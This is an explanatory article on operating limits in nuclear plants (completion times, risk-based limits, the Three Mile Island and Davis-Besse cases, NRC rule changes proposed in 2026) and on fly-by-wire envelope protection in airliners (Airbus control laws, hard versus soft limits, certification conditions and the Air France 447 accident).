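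The 24-hour check is meant to detect a common-mode failure. If technicians find a snapped wire in the failed diesel, they can usually rule out a shared cause without testing the other diesel, but not if they find water in the fuel and both tanks were filled from the same delivery. Starting the other diesel satisfies the requirement, but it gives weaker evidence about some faults than others. For example, a diesel with slightly contaminated fuel may start normally and stop six hours later. If the second diesel is also inoperable, the model specifications give the operators two hours to restore one of them before the shutdown begins.

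The 72-hour limit appears in the NRC's 1980 letter and in *AC Sources (Operating)*, an unofficial study guide to the specifications of the Salem plant in New Jersey, which has three diesels. Salem gets 12 hours if it loses a diesel and a grid circuit together. Another plant's table, in the NRC's *AC Sources*, allows seven days for one diesel but sets a 14-day cap on any one period in which the plant fails to meet the LCO, so that alternating failures cannot extend it indefinitely. In the NRC's *DC Sources*, a plant that loses one of its 125-volt battery systems has eight hours to restore it. Batteries power the controls for the switches that connect a diesel to the equipment, so a battery fault can prevent a working diesel from supplying power.

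### Calculating a completion time from risk

Engineers originally set most completion times by judgement. Since 2007, when the NRC approved an industry guide called NEI 06-09, plants with a good enough risk model have been able to apply for permission to calculate longer completion times. The model is a probabilistic risk assessment. Its main result is the core-damage frequency, the number of times per year of operation that combinations of failures are expected to damage the core.

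Taking a diesel out of service raises that frequency. The added risk is the increase multiplied by the length of the outage, so the longest acceptable outage is:

*allowed time = permitted added risk ÷ increase in core-damage frequency*

NEI 06-09 limits the added risk of core damage to 1 in 100,000. If an outage raises the core-damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year, the allowed time is 0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1 year, or about 36 days. The model specifications cap every calculated time at 30 days, so the limit for this outage is 30 days.

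The guide has a second threshold of 1 in 1,000,000 for a large early release, an accident in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby can leave. The company calculates the time to reach each threshold and uses the shorter one. Once the added risk of core damage reaches a tenth of its threshold, which takes three and a half days in this example, the company must have measures in place to reduce the danger, such as postponing work on other safety equipment. The guide forbids a company from deliberately taking equipment out of service, however briefly, if the total core-damage frequency would reach 1 in 1,000 per year.

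The time limit changes when something else breaks. Suppose a pump fails on day five, and the increase in core-damage frequency goes from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000 per year. The plant has used about 14% of its permitted risk. At the new rate, the remainder lasts a little over six days, so the limit falls from 30 days to about 11. For a planned change, staff must do this calculation before starting the work. After an unexpected failure, they must do it within 12 hours, or within the original completion time if that is shorter.

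In this example, the fixed limit of 72 hours would add a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million, and 30 days adds ten times as much, so the calculated time is less strict. However, it accounts for everything that is out of service at the same time, while an ordinary table mostly treats each system alone. It also gives managers a reason to fix the equipment that matters most. But if the risk model omits a cause of failure, or treats two machines' failures as independent when they are not, the calculated time will be too long and the calculation will not reveal the error.

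### Surveillance in use

Operators find many faults through surveillance requirements. For each accumulator, staff check every 12 hours that the valve is open and that the tank holds between 7,853 and 8,171 gallons of water. They measure the boron every 31 days and within six hours of adding water, because fresh water could dilute it.

The NRC lets staff extend the interval between regular tests by 25% to fit them around other work, so a check due every 12 hours may be done 15 hours after the last one. The extension does not apply to one-time tests, such as a check required within 12 hours of the reactor reaching a certain power. If staff discover that they have missed a test, they generally have at least 24 hours to do it before they must treat the equipment as inoperable. Equipment passes most missed tests once they are done, and shutting down the reactor just because a test was missed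 would create a risk for no benefit.

The model specifications distinguish between performing a surveillance and meeting it. Staff perform a surveillance by doing the test, but the plant meets it only while the equipment would pass. If a mechanic notices a cracked pump casing the day after a successful test, the plant no longer meets the requirement.

### Reports, amendments and emergencies

The company must tell the NRC about serious departures. Under the current rules, it must telephone within four hours of starting a shutdown that the technical specifications require, and within eight hours of finding that a main safety barrier is seriously degraded. It must then send a written report within 60 days. The company must also report, in writing, any period in which it ran the plant in a way the specifications prohibit, even if nobody noticed at the time. These reports are public, and other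 plants read them to check whether they have the same fault.

Sometimes a deadline doesn't suit the job. The plant that allows seven days for a diesel outage also had a temporary note in its table allowing 14 days if the only cause was that staff had drained a fuel tank to clean and coat it. A company must apply for a licence amendment to get a change like this. The NRC normally takes public comments for 30 days, and people affected have 60 days to ask for a hearing. According to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plants Get Minor Paperwork Tweaks* (2026), the agency can act sooner if it finds that the change involves no significant hazard, and it need not wait for the comment period to end if the delay would force a plant to shut down or reduce power.

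Even a fast amendment may take longer than the hours the company has left. The company can then ask for enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce a particular requirement for a short period. The company has to show that carrying on is no more dangerous than shutting down. For example, a plant might need one more day to finish a repair during a heatwave, when power is short and a sudden shutdown could destabilise the grid. Few companies ask for this discretion, and PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* gives an official estimate of four respondents a year for what appears to be this process.

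Finally, the operators may have no time to ask the NRC. 10 CFR 50.54(x), which the NRC added in 1983, lets them depart from the technical specifications in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect the public, and there must be no obvious action within the rules that would protect people equally well. A senior licensed operator has to approve it beforehand, and the company has to notify the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour.

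The clause allows for situations that the people who wrote the specifications could not foresee. It is narrow and does not cover departures made to save money or avoid a shutdown, and the name of the person who approved the departure is recorded. A flight computer can make this kind of exception only if its designers have programmed it in.

### Three Mile Island: a test that disabled both lines

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor coolant. Three emergency pumps started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed in each of the two lines. The steam generators boiled dry within a couple of minutes. An operator found the closed valves and opened them eight minutes into the accident.

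Staff had closed both valves for a surveillance test two days earlier and had probably not reopened them. The technical specifications did not permit the reactor to run with both lines blocked. So the company's required test of the pumps had removed the protection it was meant to confirm. It was also a common-mode failure, since one procedure disabled both lines.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the eight minutes without water did not significantly affect the outcome, although they added to the confusion. The decisive fault was a relief valve that stuck open for more than two hours and let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments, believed the system had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The operators could not learn from any LCO how much water was in the reactor, and no instrument measured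 it directly.

In 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's letter about operability asked every company to check the plant's records before taking a component out of service, as well as after finding one broken. A careful check will show when two duplicate components are out of service at once if the records are right, but at Three Mile Island staff believed that the feedwater valves were open when they were closed.

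### Davis-Besse: a leak within its limit

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the reactor vessel's head, the thick steel lid over the core. Coolant had leaked through a crack in one of the tubes that pass through the head. As the water evaporated, the boric acid in it became concentrated and ate through more than six inches (about 16 centimetres) of steel. Only the stainless steel lining, roughly a third of an inch thick, was left to hold back a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, which it was never designed to do. If it had burst, coolant would have poured out through the top of the reactor.

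The plant measured its leakage regularly. Staff worked out how much water the system was losing, subtracted the leaks they could account for, and called the rest unidentified leakage. The limit for unidentified leakage was one gallon (3.8 litres) a minute. In the years before the discovery, the measured figure was mostly around 0.1 to 0.2 gallons a minute, far below the limit, so the operators were not required to act.

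The technical specifications also set a stricter limit of zero leakage through the body of a component, such as a pipe wall or the vessel wall, because such a leak means the metal itself has failed. The plant was breaching this limit the whole time, but staff could not measure this kind of leakage separately. A small leak through the metal showed up only as part of the unidentified total, where it looked like a worn seal. In practice, the plant enforced the limit its instruments could check, and the more important one had no effect until somebody saw the hole.

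Filters in the plant's air monitors also began clogging with rust and boric acid. Staff had been changing them about once a month, but now had to change them every other day. Boric acid had piled up on the head, and workers had not fully cleaned it off during earlier shutdowns. No LCO set a numerical limit and a deadline for any of these signs, and the company treated them as maintenance problems.

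The regulator, the NRC, also had a chance to act. After other plants found cracked tubes in 2001, its staff prepared an order that would have made Davis-Besse shut down for an inspection by the end of that year. The owner, FirstEnergy, objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The plant then stayed shut for two years. In 2003 the NRC ordered all owners of pressurised-water reactors to inspect their reactor heads directly instead of inferring their condition from the leak rate. In 2005 it proposed a fine of $5.45 million over Davis-Besse.

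### What the 2026 overhaul would change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to comprehensively revise its regulations. Two of the resulting proposals concern how operators use technical specifications, but neither appears to change the basic scheme of LCOs, required actions and completion times.

The larger one came out on 1 July 2026. The summary of major provisions in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not include any change to 10 CFR 50.36, the rule that governs technical specifications, though a proposal of more than 550 pages could contain smaller edits to it. Several provisions would affect the analysis from which the limits come:

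- Companies could use risk calculations to show that a change to the plant needs no prior approval. Under the existing rule, a change that requires new technical specifications always needs a licence amendment.
- They could propose alternatives to fixed criteria, which Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes as often being numerical limits on temperature, pressure or dose.
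- The rules would define "design basis event" for the first time in their general list of definitions, with guidance on how likely an event must be to count.
- Applicants would no longer have to analyse the sudden ejection of a control rod, and could propose a different accident suited to their design.

The last two matter most for LCOs, because a shorter or different list of accidents could leave a new plant with fewer LCOs even if 10 CFR 50.36 does not change. Plants already running would keep their current licences unless they applied for a change.

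The second proposal, from September, concerns what happens after a departure. It would update the rules for reporting non-emergency events and reduce routine record-keeping, as gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). Fewer reports would save companies work, but the regulator and other plants would be less likely to spot a pattern like the clogged filters at Davis-Besse.

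Both rules were still proposals in the autumn. Comments on the July rule closed on 31 August, and Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the commission would review it around the end of the year or early in 2027. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), listed a May proposal and a 23 November final version for the September rule, but the proposal came four months late. SEJ's *A ‘Wholesale Revision’ Of US Nuclear Rules Is On The Table* (2026) still described the revision as under consideration at the start of October.

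The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, supports much of the programme. But in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, published in September, it asked the NRC to add guardrails, to publish what its staff send to the commissioners, and to check that the new rules work together.

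## How fly-by-wire controls keep an aircraft inside its limits

Nuclear operators usually have hours to act when a plant departs from its limits, but an aircraft can leave its envelope in seconds, too quickly for its crew to consult an action table. Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft therefore write many of the limits into the control laws, the rules flight computers use to turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

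### Angle of attack, stall and load factor

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. An aircraft sinking fast with its nose level has zero pitch but a high angle of attack. Lift grows with the angle of attack until the air stops following the wing's upper surface. Then the lift drops and the aircraft stalls. For a given flap position, weight changes the speed at which an aircraft stalls but barely changes the angle, so the angle is a better quantity to limit than the speed.

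The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and pilots express it in g. It is 1 g in steady level flight, while in a 2 g pull-up the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight and everyone on board feels twice as heavy. Rogers (1999), in *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the US pilots' union, gives the usual structural limit for an airliner as 2.5 g. The rules require the structure to withstand at least 50% more than that, about 3.8 g, without failing.

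### From the sidestick to the elevators

When the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls back on the sidestick, a small handgrip beside the seat, the stick sends an electrical signal to the flight computers. On an older aircraft, the same movement would pull cables or open valves to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down. *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, lists seven flight computers on the A320: two for the elevators and ailerons, three for the spoilers and elevators, and two "flight augmentation" computers.

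The computers also receive the aircraft's speed, altitude, acceleration and angle of attack, and the positions of the flaps and landing gear. In normal law, the mode for an aircraft without serious faults, the stick's position sets a target load factor. The computers calculate how far to move the elevators, signal the hydraulic actuators that move them, and adjust as new measurements arrive. The whole horizontal tail then moves to take over the load from the elevators. When the pilot lets go, the stick returns to the centre, which sets the target to 1 g, and the aircraft keeps to its new flight path. The same pull sets the same target at any speed, although the elevators move less when the aircraft flies faster.

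More exactly, the computers control a mixture of load factor and pitch rate that engineers call C\* ("C-star"). Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, give it as:

*C\* = load factor at the pilot's seat + (speed ÷ g) × pitch rate*

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a steady pull-up from level flight, the second term equals the load factor minus 1, so C\* is twice the load factor, minus 1. Requesting a C\* of 2 therefore means requesting 1.5 g. Including the pitch rate gives the computers an earlier sign of how the aircraft is responding, because the nose starts to rotate before the lift has built up.

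Pulling the stick all the way back commands the highest load factor the control law allows. That maximum is below 3 g, so the pilot cannot command 3 g with any stick position. Unlike a reactor trip, which does nothing until the plant reaches the trip setting, most envelope protection works through the same computers and control surfaces as ordinary flying, and the pilot keeps flying the aircraft while it acts.

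### The protections in normal law

Airbus lists protections for load factor, angle of attack, pitch, bank and high speed, along with functions that warn of low speed or add thrust. On the A330, whose control laws largely match the A320's, these work from take-off until the aircraft descends to 100 feet above the ground to land.

The computers keep the load factor between −1 g and +2.5 g when the flaps and other high-lift devices are retracted, and between 0 and +2 g when they are extended. *Normal Load Factor limiting System* (2010), from the European regulator EASA, gives the same four values for the A350 and adds that the limits for the A320 and later types had always followed the structural envelope in the general rules.

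Airbus sets two angles of attack, alpha-prot and alpha-max, that depend on the flap setting. Above alpha-prot, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. Pulling it all the way back gives alpha-max, which is below the stall angle. This protection takes priority over all the others. A related function, alpha-floor, sets the engines to full thrust when the angle gets too high, since an aircraft that stays near alpha-max with little thrust may sink into the ground even though it will not stall.

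The controls limit pitch to 30° above the horizon and 15° below it. *A320 Protections*, a pilots' forum post that appears to reproduce the aircraft's manual, gives tighter upper limits of 25° at low speed, and 25° falling to 20° with the flaps fully extended. A steep climb uses up speed quickly and so brings the aircraft closer to a stall, though it is not dangerous in itself.

**Bank.** The aircraft holds whatever bank angle the pilot has set, up to 33°. Beyond that, the pilot has to hold the stick to the side, and if they let go, the aircraft rolls back to 33°. Pushing the stick all the way banks the aircraft to 67°.

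**High speed.** Each aircraft type has a maximum operating speed, which is 350 knots for the A320 at lower altitudes. The protection starts no later than 6 knots above that speed, according to FlyByWire's *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for flight simulator users. The computers then raise the nose and reduce the pilot's ability to lower it. If the pilot holds the stick fully forward, the speed settles at around 16 knots above the maximum, according to an earlier version of the guide. Both margins come from the simulator's developers rather than from Airbus.

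These protections let a pilot move the sidestick fully in any direction at any speed, but Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, a reference page for pilots, warns that the same is not true of the rudder.

### Bank angle, load factor and stall: a worked example

The limits on bank and load factor are closely related. In a turn, the lift tilts sideways with the wings, and only its vertical part holds the aircraft up. To stay level, the pilot has to increase the lift until the vertical part equals the weight:

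*lift × cos(bank angle) = weight*

Since the load factor is lift divided by weight, it follows that:

*load factor = 1 ÷ cos(bank angle)*

At any given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of speed, so the stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor. An aircraft at its stalling angle that needs 2.56 times the lift must fly √2.56 = 1.6 times as fast.

| Bank in a level turn | Load factor | Increase in stall speed |
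|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 g | 0% |
| 33° | 1.19 g | 9% |
| 45° | 1.41 g | 19% |
| 60° | 2.00 g | 41% |
| 67° | 2.56 g | 60% |

A level turn at 66.4° of bank requires 2.5 g, the structural limit, so the 67° bank limit is almost exactly the steepest level turn that the structure allows. At 67°, the load factor protection limits the aircraft to 2.5 g, so the wings support only about 98% of its weight and the aircraft starts to descend gently. With the flaps extended, the limit is 2 g, so the steepest level turn is 60°, and at 67° the wings would support only 78% of the weight.

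The angle-of-attack protection may act before either of these limits. An aircraft that stalls at 130 knots in level flight would stall at 208 knots in a level turn at 67° of bank. At 180 knots, it would stall in a level turn at just under 59°, so the protection has to take over at a shallower bank than that. On the A330, the bank limit falls from 67° to 45° once this protection is active. The operating envelope is therefore narrower than the separate limits would allow. The computers recalculate it continuously, so the pilot does not have to remember a chart.

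### When the structure relies on the protection

High-speed protection also affects how strong the aircraft has to be. Engineers must show that the aircraft stays controllable and free of flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing or tail, up to a design dive speed set above the maximum operating speed. The gap between the two speeds allows for accidental dives.

The usual US rule bases that gap on a manoeuvre. The aircraft starts at its design cruising speed, descends along a path 7.5° below its original one for 20 seconds, and then pulls out at 1.5 g. The design dive speed has to allow for the speed the aircraft gains. On the A380, the high-speed protection would stop the pilot from completing this manoeuvre, so Airbus asked to use a smaller gap. A lower dive speed reduces the loads on the structure, and Airbus' *Tuning of High Speed Protections* (2023) describes the weight saving as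 significant. Test pilots fly the dives in normal law to check that the aircraft stays below its design dive speed.

The structure then has enough margin only while the protection works. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the smaller gap but required safeguards, which its *Special Conditions* (2006) sets out. They include a reliability target. If the protection does not meet the stricter of two reliability standards, its failure must also trigger an alert, and the flight manual must tell the pilots to restore the usual margin by slowing down. The aircraft may not take off again with the protection out of order. Nuclear operating limits likewise cover equipment that the safety analysis relies on and specify what operators must do when it fails.

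### Giving protections up after failures

Envelope protection relies on sensor data. If the sensors wrongly indicate that the angle of attack is too high, the computers will lower the nose of an aircraft that is flying normally, and the pilot cannot overrule them by pulling harder. So Airbus designed the computers to drop protections and return authority to the pilot in steps when the data, or the equipment that moves the control surfaces, becomes unreliable.

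An A330 has three air data units, which supply measurements such as speed. If one disagrees with the other two, the computers can usually reject it. If the computers lose two units, they have nothing to check the third against.

| Protection | Normal law | Alternate law 1 | Alternate law 2 | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bank | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Pitch | Yes | No | No | No |
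| Angle of attack | Yes | Reduced | Reduced or lost | No |
| High speed | Yes | Reduced | Reduced or lost | No |

The computers switch to alternate law 1 after faults such as the loss of the flap position sensors, and to alternate law 2 after faults in two air data units or if both engines stop. In alternate law 1, the aircraft no longer has automatic stall protection. As it slows down, the computers lower the nose based on airspeed instead of angle of attack, and a voice calls "stall". The pilot then has to recover as in an older aircraft. Load factor protection remains in both versions, probably because accelerometers inside the aircraft measure the load factor without relying on probes in the airflow.

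The computers switch to direct law if all three inertial units or all three primary computers fail. The control surfaces then follow the stick directly, with no protections, and the pilot has to trim the aircraft by hand. If every computer loses power, the pilots still have a mechanical link to the horizontal tail and the rudder, which lets them fly level while they restart the system.

Airbus says the normal-law protections stay available after any single system failure, but some or all may be lost after several. SKYbrary lists a few single faults that put the A330 into alternate law 1, including a fault in an elevator or an air data unit, so the two accounts do not fully agree. Either way, losing most of the protections normally takes more than one failure.

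Checking one sensor against another does not help if the same cause has affected both. Boeing's head of flight testing told Rogers about lightning strikes that had welded both angle-of-attack vanes in place. This is a common-mode failure, like the flood at Fukushima, but it is harder to notice because two vanes stuck at the same angle give matching readings, which the computers may keep using.

An aircraft in flight has no equivalent of a reactor's cold shutdown, so when a fault disables some of the automatic protections, the pilot has to take over with less help than usual. Several accidents have begun this way.

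### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed by any movement of the stick in normal law. The computers on the 777, Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, also detect when the aircraft is approaching a stall, an excessive bank or an excessive speed, but they respond with warnings and by making the controls harder to move. A pilot who pulls hard enough can go past the limit. The 777 also has a guarded switch that disconnects the main flight computers, and in 1999 Airbus had no equivalent.

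The best argument for hard limits is that they help a pilot escape danger quickly. In an older aircraft, a pilot who hears a ground proximity warning has to pull up sharply enough to clear the ground without stalling or breaking the aircraft, and the best angle is difficult to hold under stress. An Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there, because the flight controls keep the aircraft from stalling or exceeding its structural limits.

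The pilots' union tested this by flying simulated escapes from terrain in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made simple, preset control inputs. When they flew towards a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330, and they needed no special training to pull the stick fully back. Rogers found that no US airline with these Airbus aircraft had been following the full-back-stick procedure, because none thought it was prudent.

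Airbus also studied how pilots use the extra manoeuvring capability that older aircraft have beyond their structural limits. According to the summary in the FAA's A380 document, pilots rarely or never used it to avoid a collision. Airbus concluded that its other protections would have prevented most of the recorded upsets in which pilots exceeded the structural limit while recovering.

The best argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot may have to risk bending the wings to avoid hitting the ground, and the 50% structural margin means that the aircraft may survive a pull-up beyond 2.5 g. Aviation Today (1999) described a 777 pilot with a windscreen "full of rocks" who could pull 5 g if necessary. In an example from Rogers, a simulated Boeing 727 recovered from a dive by pulling 3.5 to 4 g, losing more than 5,000 feet and levelling out less than 5,000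 feet above the ground. It would have lost considerably more height if it had been limited to 2.5 g.

Rogers also calculated how much margin a pilot might be giving up. The 2.5 g limit applies at the aircraft's maximum weight, and an A320 at the end of a flight is lighter. At 169,750 pounds, 2.5 g plus the 50% margin puts a load of about 637,000 pounds on the wings. At 130,000 pounds, the same load corresponds to 4.9 g. But a senior Airbus engineer told Rogers that no engineering analysis showed the wings would hold at 4.9 g, since the rules required proof only up to 3.8 g.

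A military example better supports the argument about unforeseen emergencies. The F-16 had hard limits, and its designers' calculations had not predicted a kind of deep stall that pilots later met in flight. The computers limited the controls too much for the pilots to recover, so they had to eject. The manufacturer later added a manual override.

After the tests, the union's pilots still preferred soft limits, though they called this a subjective judgement. Their results favour hard limits in the emergency they tested, but no planned test can show which kind works better in an emergency that nobody has thought of. The union had an interest in pilots' authority, but Rogers proposed that Airbus keep its hard limits and add a button to switch them off, rather than simply copy Boeing. Some unpublished research suggested that increasing the force needed to move the controls works poorly on a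 small sidestick, so Airbus may not have been free to choose soft limits.

Accident rates suggest that envelope protection is worth having, but they do not show whether hard or soft limits are better. Airbus reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generation of airliners, which have envelope protection. However, these aircraft also have other improvements, and the fly-by-wire aircraft that Airbus names include Boeing's 777 and 787. SKYbrary's *SE040* (2022) recommends protection against low speed and excessive bank in new designs, and accepts either hard or soft limits.

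Both kinds depend on the designers setting the limit correctly. Lombaerts and colleagues point out that current limits are fixed in advance and do not adjust to damage or ice. Ice on the wings can make them stall at a lower angle of attack than alpha-max, so an aircraft could stall while the computers still allowed the pilot to pull back. Regulators require manufacturers to test the protection with specified amounts of ice, which covers the expected cases. The researchers designed a system that estimates the real envelope in flight and moves the limits to match, and airline crews who tried it in a simulator found it considerably helpful.

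### How the protections got their legal form

The general rules for airliners were written without fly-by-wire limits in mind. In an older aircraft, only the wings and elevators limit how hard the pilot can pull. EASA explained that such an aircraft can exceed its structural limits when it is fast, light and low, but cannot reach them when it is slow, heavy and high. The handling rules indirectly ensured that pilots had enough control. They set no minimum load factor that a pilot must be able to command, because no control system limited it.

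Under US law, if the general rules are inadequate for a novel feature of an aircraft, the FAA writes a special condition, a safety requirement for that aircraft type. It must provide the same level of safety as the existing rules. Holt (1987), in *The Certification Challenge of the High Technology Aircraft of the 1990's*, reported that the FAA had written about 25 special conditions for the A320, and expected them to become the baseline for later fly-by-wire aircraft.

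That is largely what happened. Most of the 15 special conditions that the FAA issued together for the A380 in 2006 repeat earlier ones with few changes. Those on envelope protection require the following:

- The load factor limit must allow at least +2.5 g and −1 g with the flaps retracted, and at least +2 g and 0 g with them extended.
- The high-speed protection must not get in the way of normal flight at any speed up to the overspeed warning.
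- The pilot must be able to reach a bank of 65°, without excessive force, and any pitch needed in an emergency.
- The pilot must not be able to stall the aircraft. If this protection fails, a conventional stall warning has to replace it.
- Protections must come in smoothly and must not conflict when two act together.
- A failed sensor must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely.
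- If the aircraft ends up outside its limits anyway, the computers must not hinder the recovery.

Most of these requirements restrict the protection rather than the pilot. The FAA let the manufacturer choose whether to add a load factor limit, but required any such limit to leave the pilot enough freedom. Only the stall protection is required to stop the pilot, because the A380 relies on it in place of the usual stall warning.

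The last requirement was missing from the draft. Boeing, which as a competitor had good reason to read the draft closely, was the only company to comment. It pointed out that earlier Airbus aircraft had been subject to the requirement. The FAA replied that it had left the paragraph out by mistake, and it improved the rule by restoring it.

Manufacturers also help shape the conditions that apply to them. EASA proposed its load factor condition for the A350 in January 2009. That October, Airbus asked to reduce the limit gradually to 2.25 g above the maximum operating speed. EASA agreed in July 2010, after its structures specialists accepted the change, and planned a public consultation because the condition now differed from earlier ones.

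A working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots concluded in the FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) that the conditions written for each aircraft type had aimed at a fairly consistent level of safety but differed between authorities and between aircraft. The group proposed replacing them with general rules. Its members agreed on the structure of those rules but disagreed on some details, including whether the rules should state failure rates.

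The FAA used part of this work in FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR, a long-range relative of the A320. Six general requirements replaced the separate conditions on load factor, high speed, pitch and bank:

- The protections must not unduly limit manoeuvring, or interfere with what pilots need to do in normal flight and emergencies.
- They must come in at a suitable point for the phase of flight, without conflicting with the pilot's control.
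- If the aircraft briefly overshoots a limit, for example in a gust, it must remain safe.
- The protections must not make the aircraft harder to control in expected turbulence, or hinder recovery from wind shear, a sudden change in the wind.
- They must not work against each other.
- They must not hinder recovery from outside the envelope.

None of the six conditions contains a number. The 2006 conditions required Airbus to allow at least 2.5 g, while the 2023 ones leave the company and the FAA to agree on what would "unduly" limit the pilot. This wording can cover designs that nobody has thought of yet, but it makes the outcome depend more on the regulator's judgement. Britain's nuclear regulator wants operating rules without vague qualifiers and would not accept such wording in a control room. The wording is easier to defend in aircraft design, because engineers have years to argue over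 a design and the finished computers contain exact numbers. The FAA received one comment on the draft, from the pilots' union, which supported it.

The FAA covered stall protection in a separate document, *Special Conditions* (2024). Test pilots must slow the aircraft by no more than one knot per second until the stick is fully back, then hold it there, both in straight flight and in turns at 30° of bank. The nose must not drop as it would in a stall, and the aircraft must not roll on its own. The pilots repeat the manoeuvre while slowing the aircraft more quickly, and with ice on the wings. Boeing asked the FAA to follow the 2017 proposals more closely on several points, but the FAA mostly declined because it considered its existing wording safe enough.

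The proposed general rules had still not replaced special conditions by 2025, when the FAA issued another special condition for the high-speed protection on the Gulfstream G400, a business jet (text on FR Tracker). Gulfstream, like Airbus with the A380, wanted a smaller gap between cruising speed and dive speed.

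## How envelope protection has failed in service

Few accidents involve envelope protection, and investigators have reconstructed most of them almost second by second from flight recorders. In some, the computers had switched off the protection before the crew needed it. In others, the computers lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying safely.

### Air France 447: the protection had switched off

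On 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Soon after 2 a.m. UTC it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, near a line of storms. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls.

An A330 measures its speed with three pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. On this flight, ice crystals probably collected inside them faster than the heaters could melt them, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation agency BEA, explains that the flight computers normally use the middle one of the three speeds. If they cannot find two that agree, or if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in a second, they switch to alternate law. The angle-of-attack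 vanes still worked, but the safe angle depends partly on speed, and the computers no longer had a usable speed.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The computers switch to alternate law, without angle-of-attack protection; the co-pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display recovers; the aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing |
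| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the co-pilot flying selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| About 1 minute 40 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

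In normal law, the computers would have kept the same pull on the stick from stalling the aircraft. In alternate law they followed the pilot's inputs, and the aircraft left its envelope within a minute. The angle of attack later passed 40° and never fell below 35° again. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.

The design of the stall warning added to the confusion. Angle-of-attack vanes need a strong airflow to read accurately, so the computers treat their readings as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. The A330 stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct, the speed readings recovered and the warning started again.

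The crew also had to work out the original fault themselves. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the cockpit screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. The A330 in alternate law also gives little warning through the stick. In an older aircraft, a pilot who holds height while slowing down has to pull harder and harder, but the A330 in this mode can slow down and stall with nobody touching the stick. Certification authorities had accepted that behaviour because the aircraft had envelope protection, but the behaviour remained after the protection was lost.

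BEA looked at seventeen losses of speed readings similar to the one on Air France 447 and found that those crews also struggled. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they saw. Those crews kept control, so the Air France 447 pilots' handling still mattered. However, neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning.

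The designers had assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. BEA concluded that one profound surprise can defeat all these steps, and called this a "common failure mode" of the safety model. In reactor terms, the crew's handling and the written procedure were two layers of defence with a shared weakness. A similar failure followed in December 2014, when an AirAsia A320 went into alternate law after somebody on board cut power to two of its computers while dealing with a minor fault. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 162 people on board died.

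Air France had begun replacing the probes with a newer model on 30 May 2009, two days before the accident. EASA had studied earlier cases of icing and decided not to make the change compulsory. After the accident, it banned the old model from these aircraft and allowed no more than one of the newer model on each. BEA recommended that regulators consider an angle-of-attack display for pilots, review the 60-knot cut-off, and have crews practise flying in every control law, with unexpected events included in the training.

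EASA's test pilots then repeated the failure in a simulator and confirmed its existing rating of "major", which is below the ratings for failures expected to kill people. A test pilot in a simulator knows that something is about to fail, which weakens the test.

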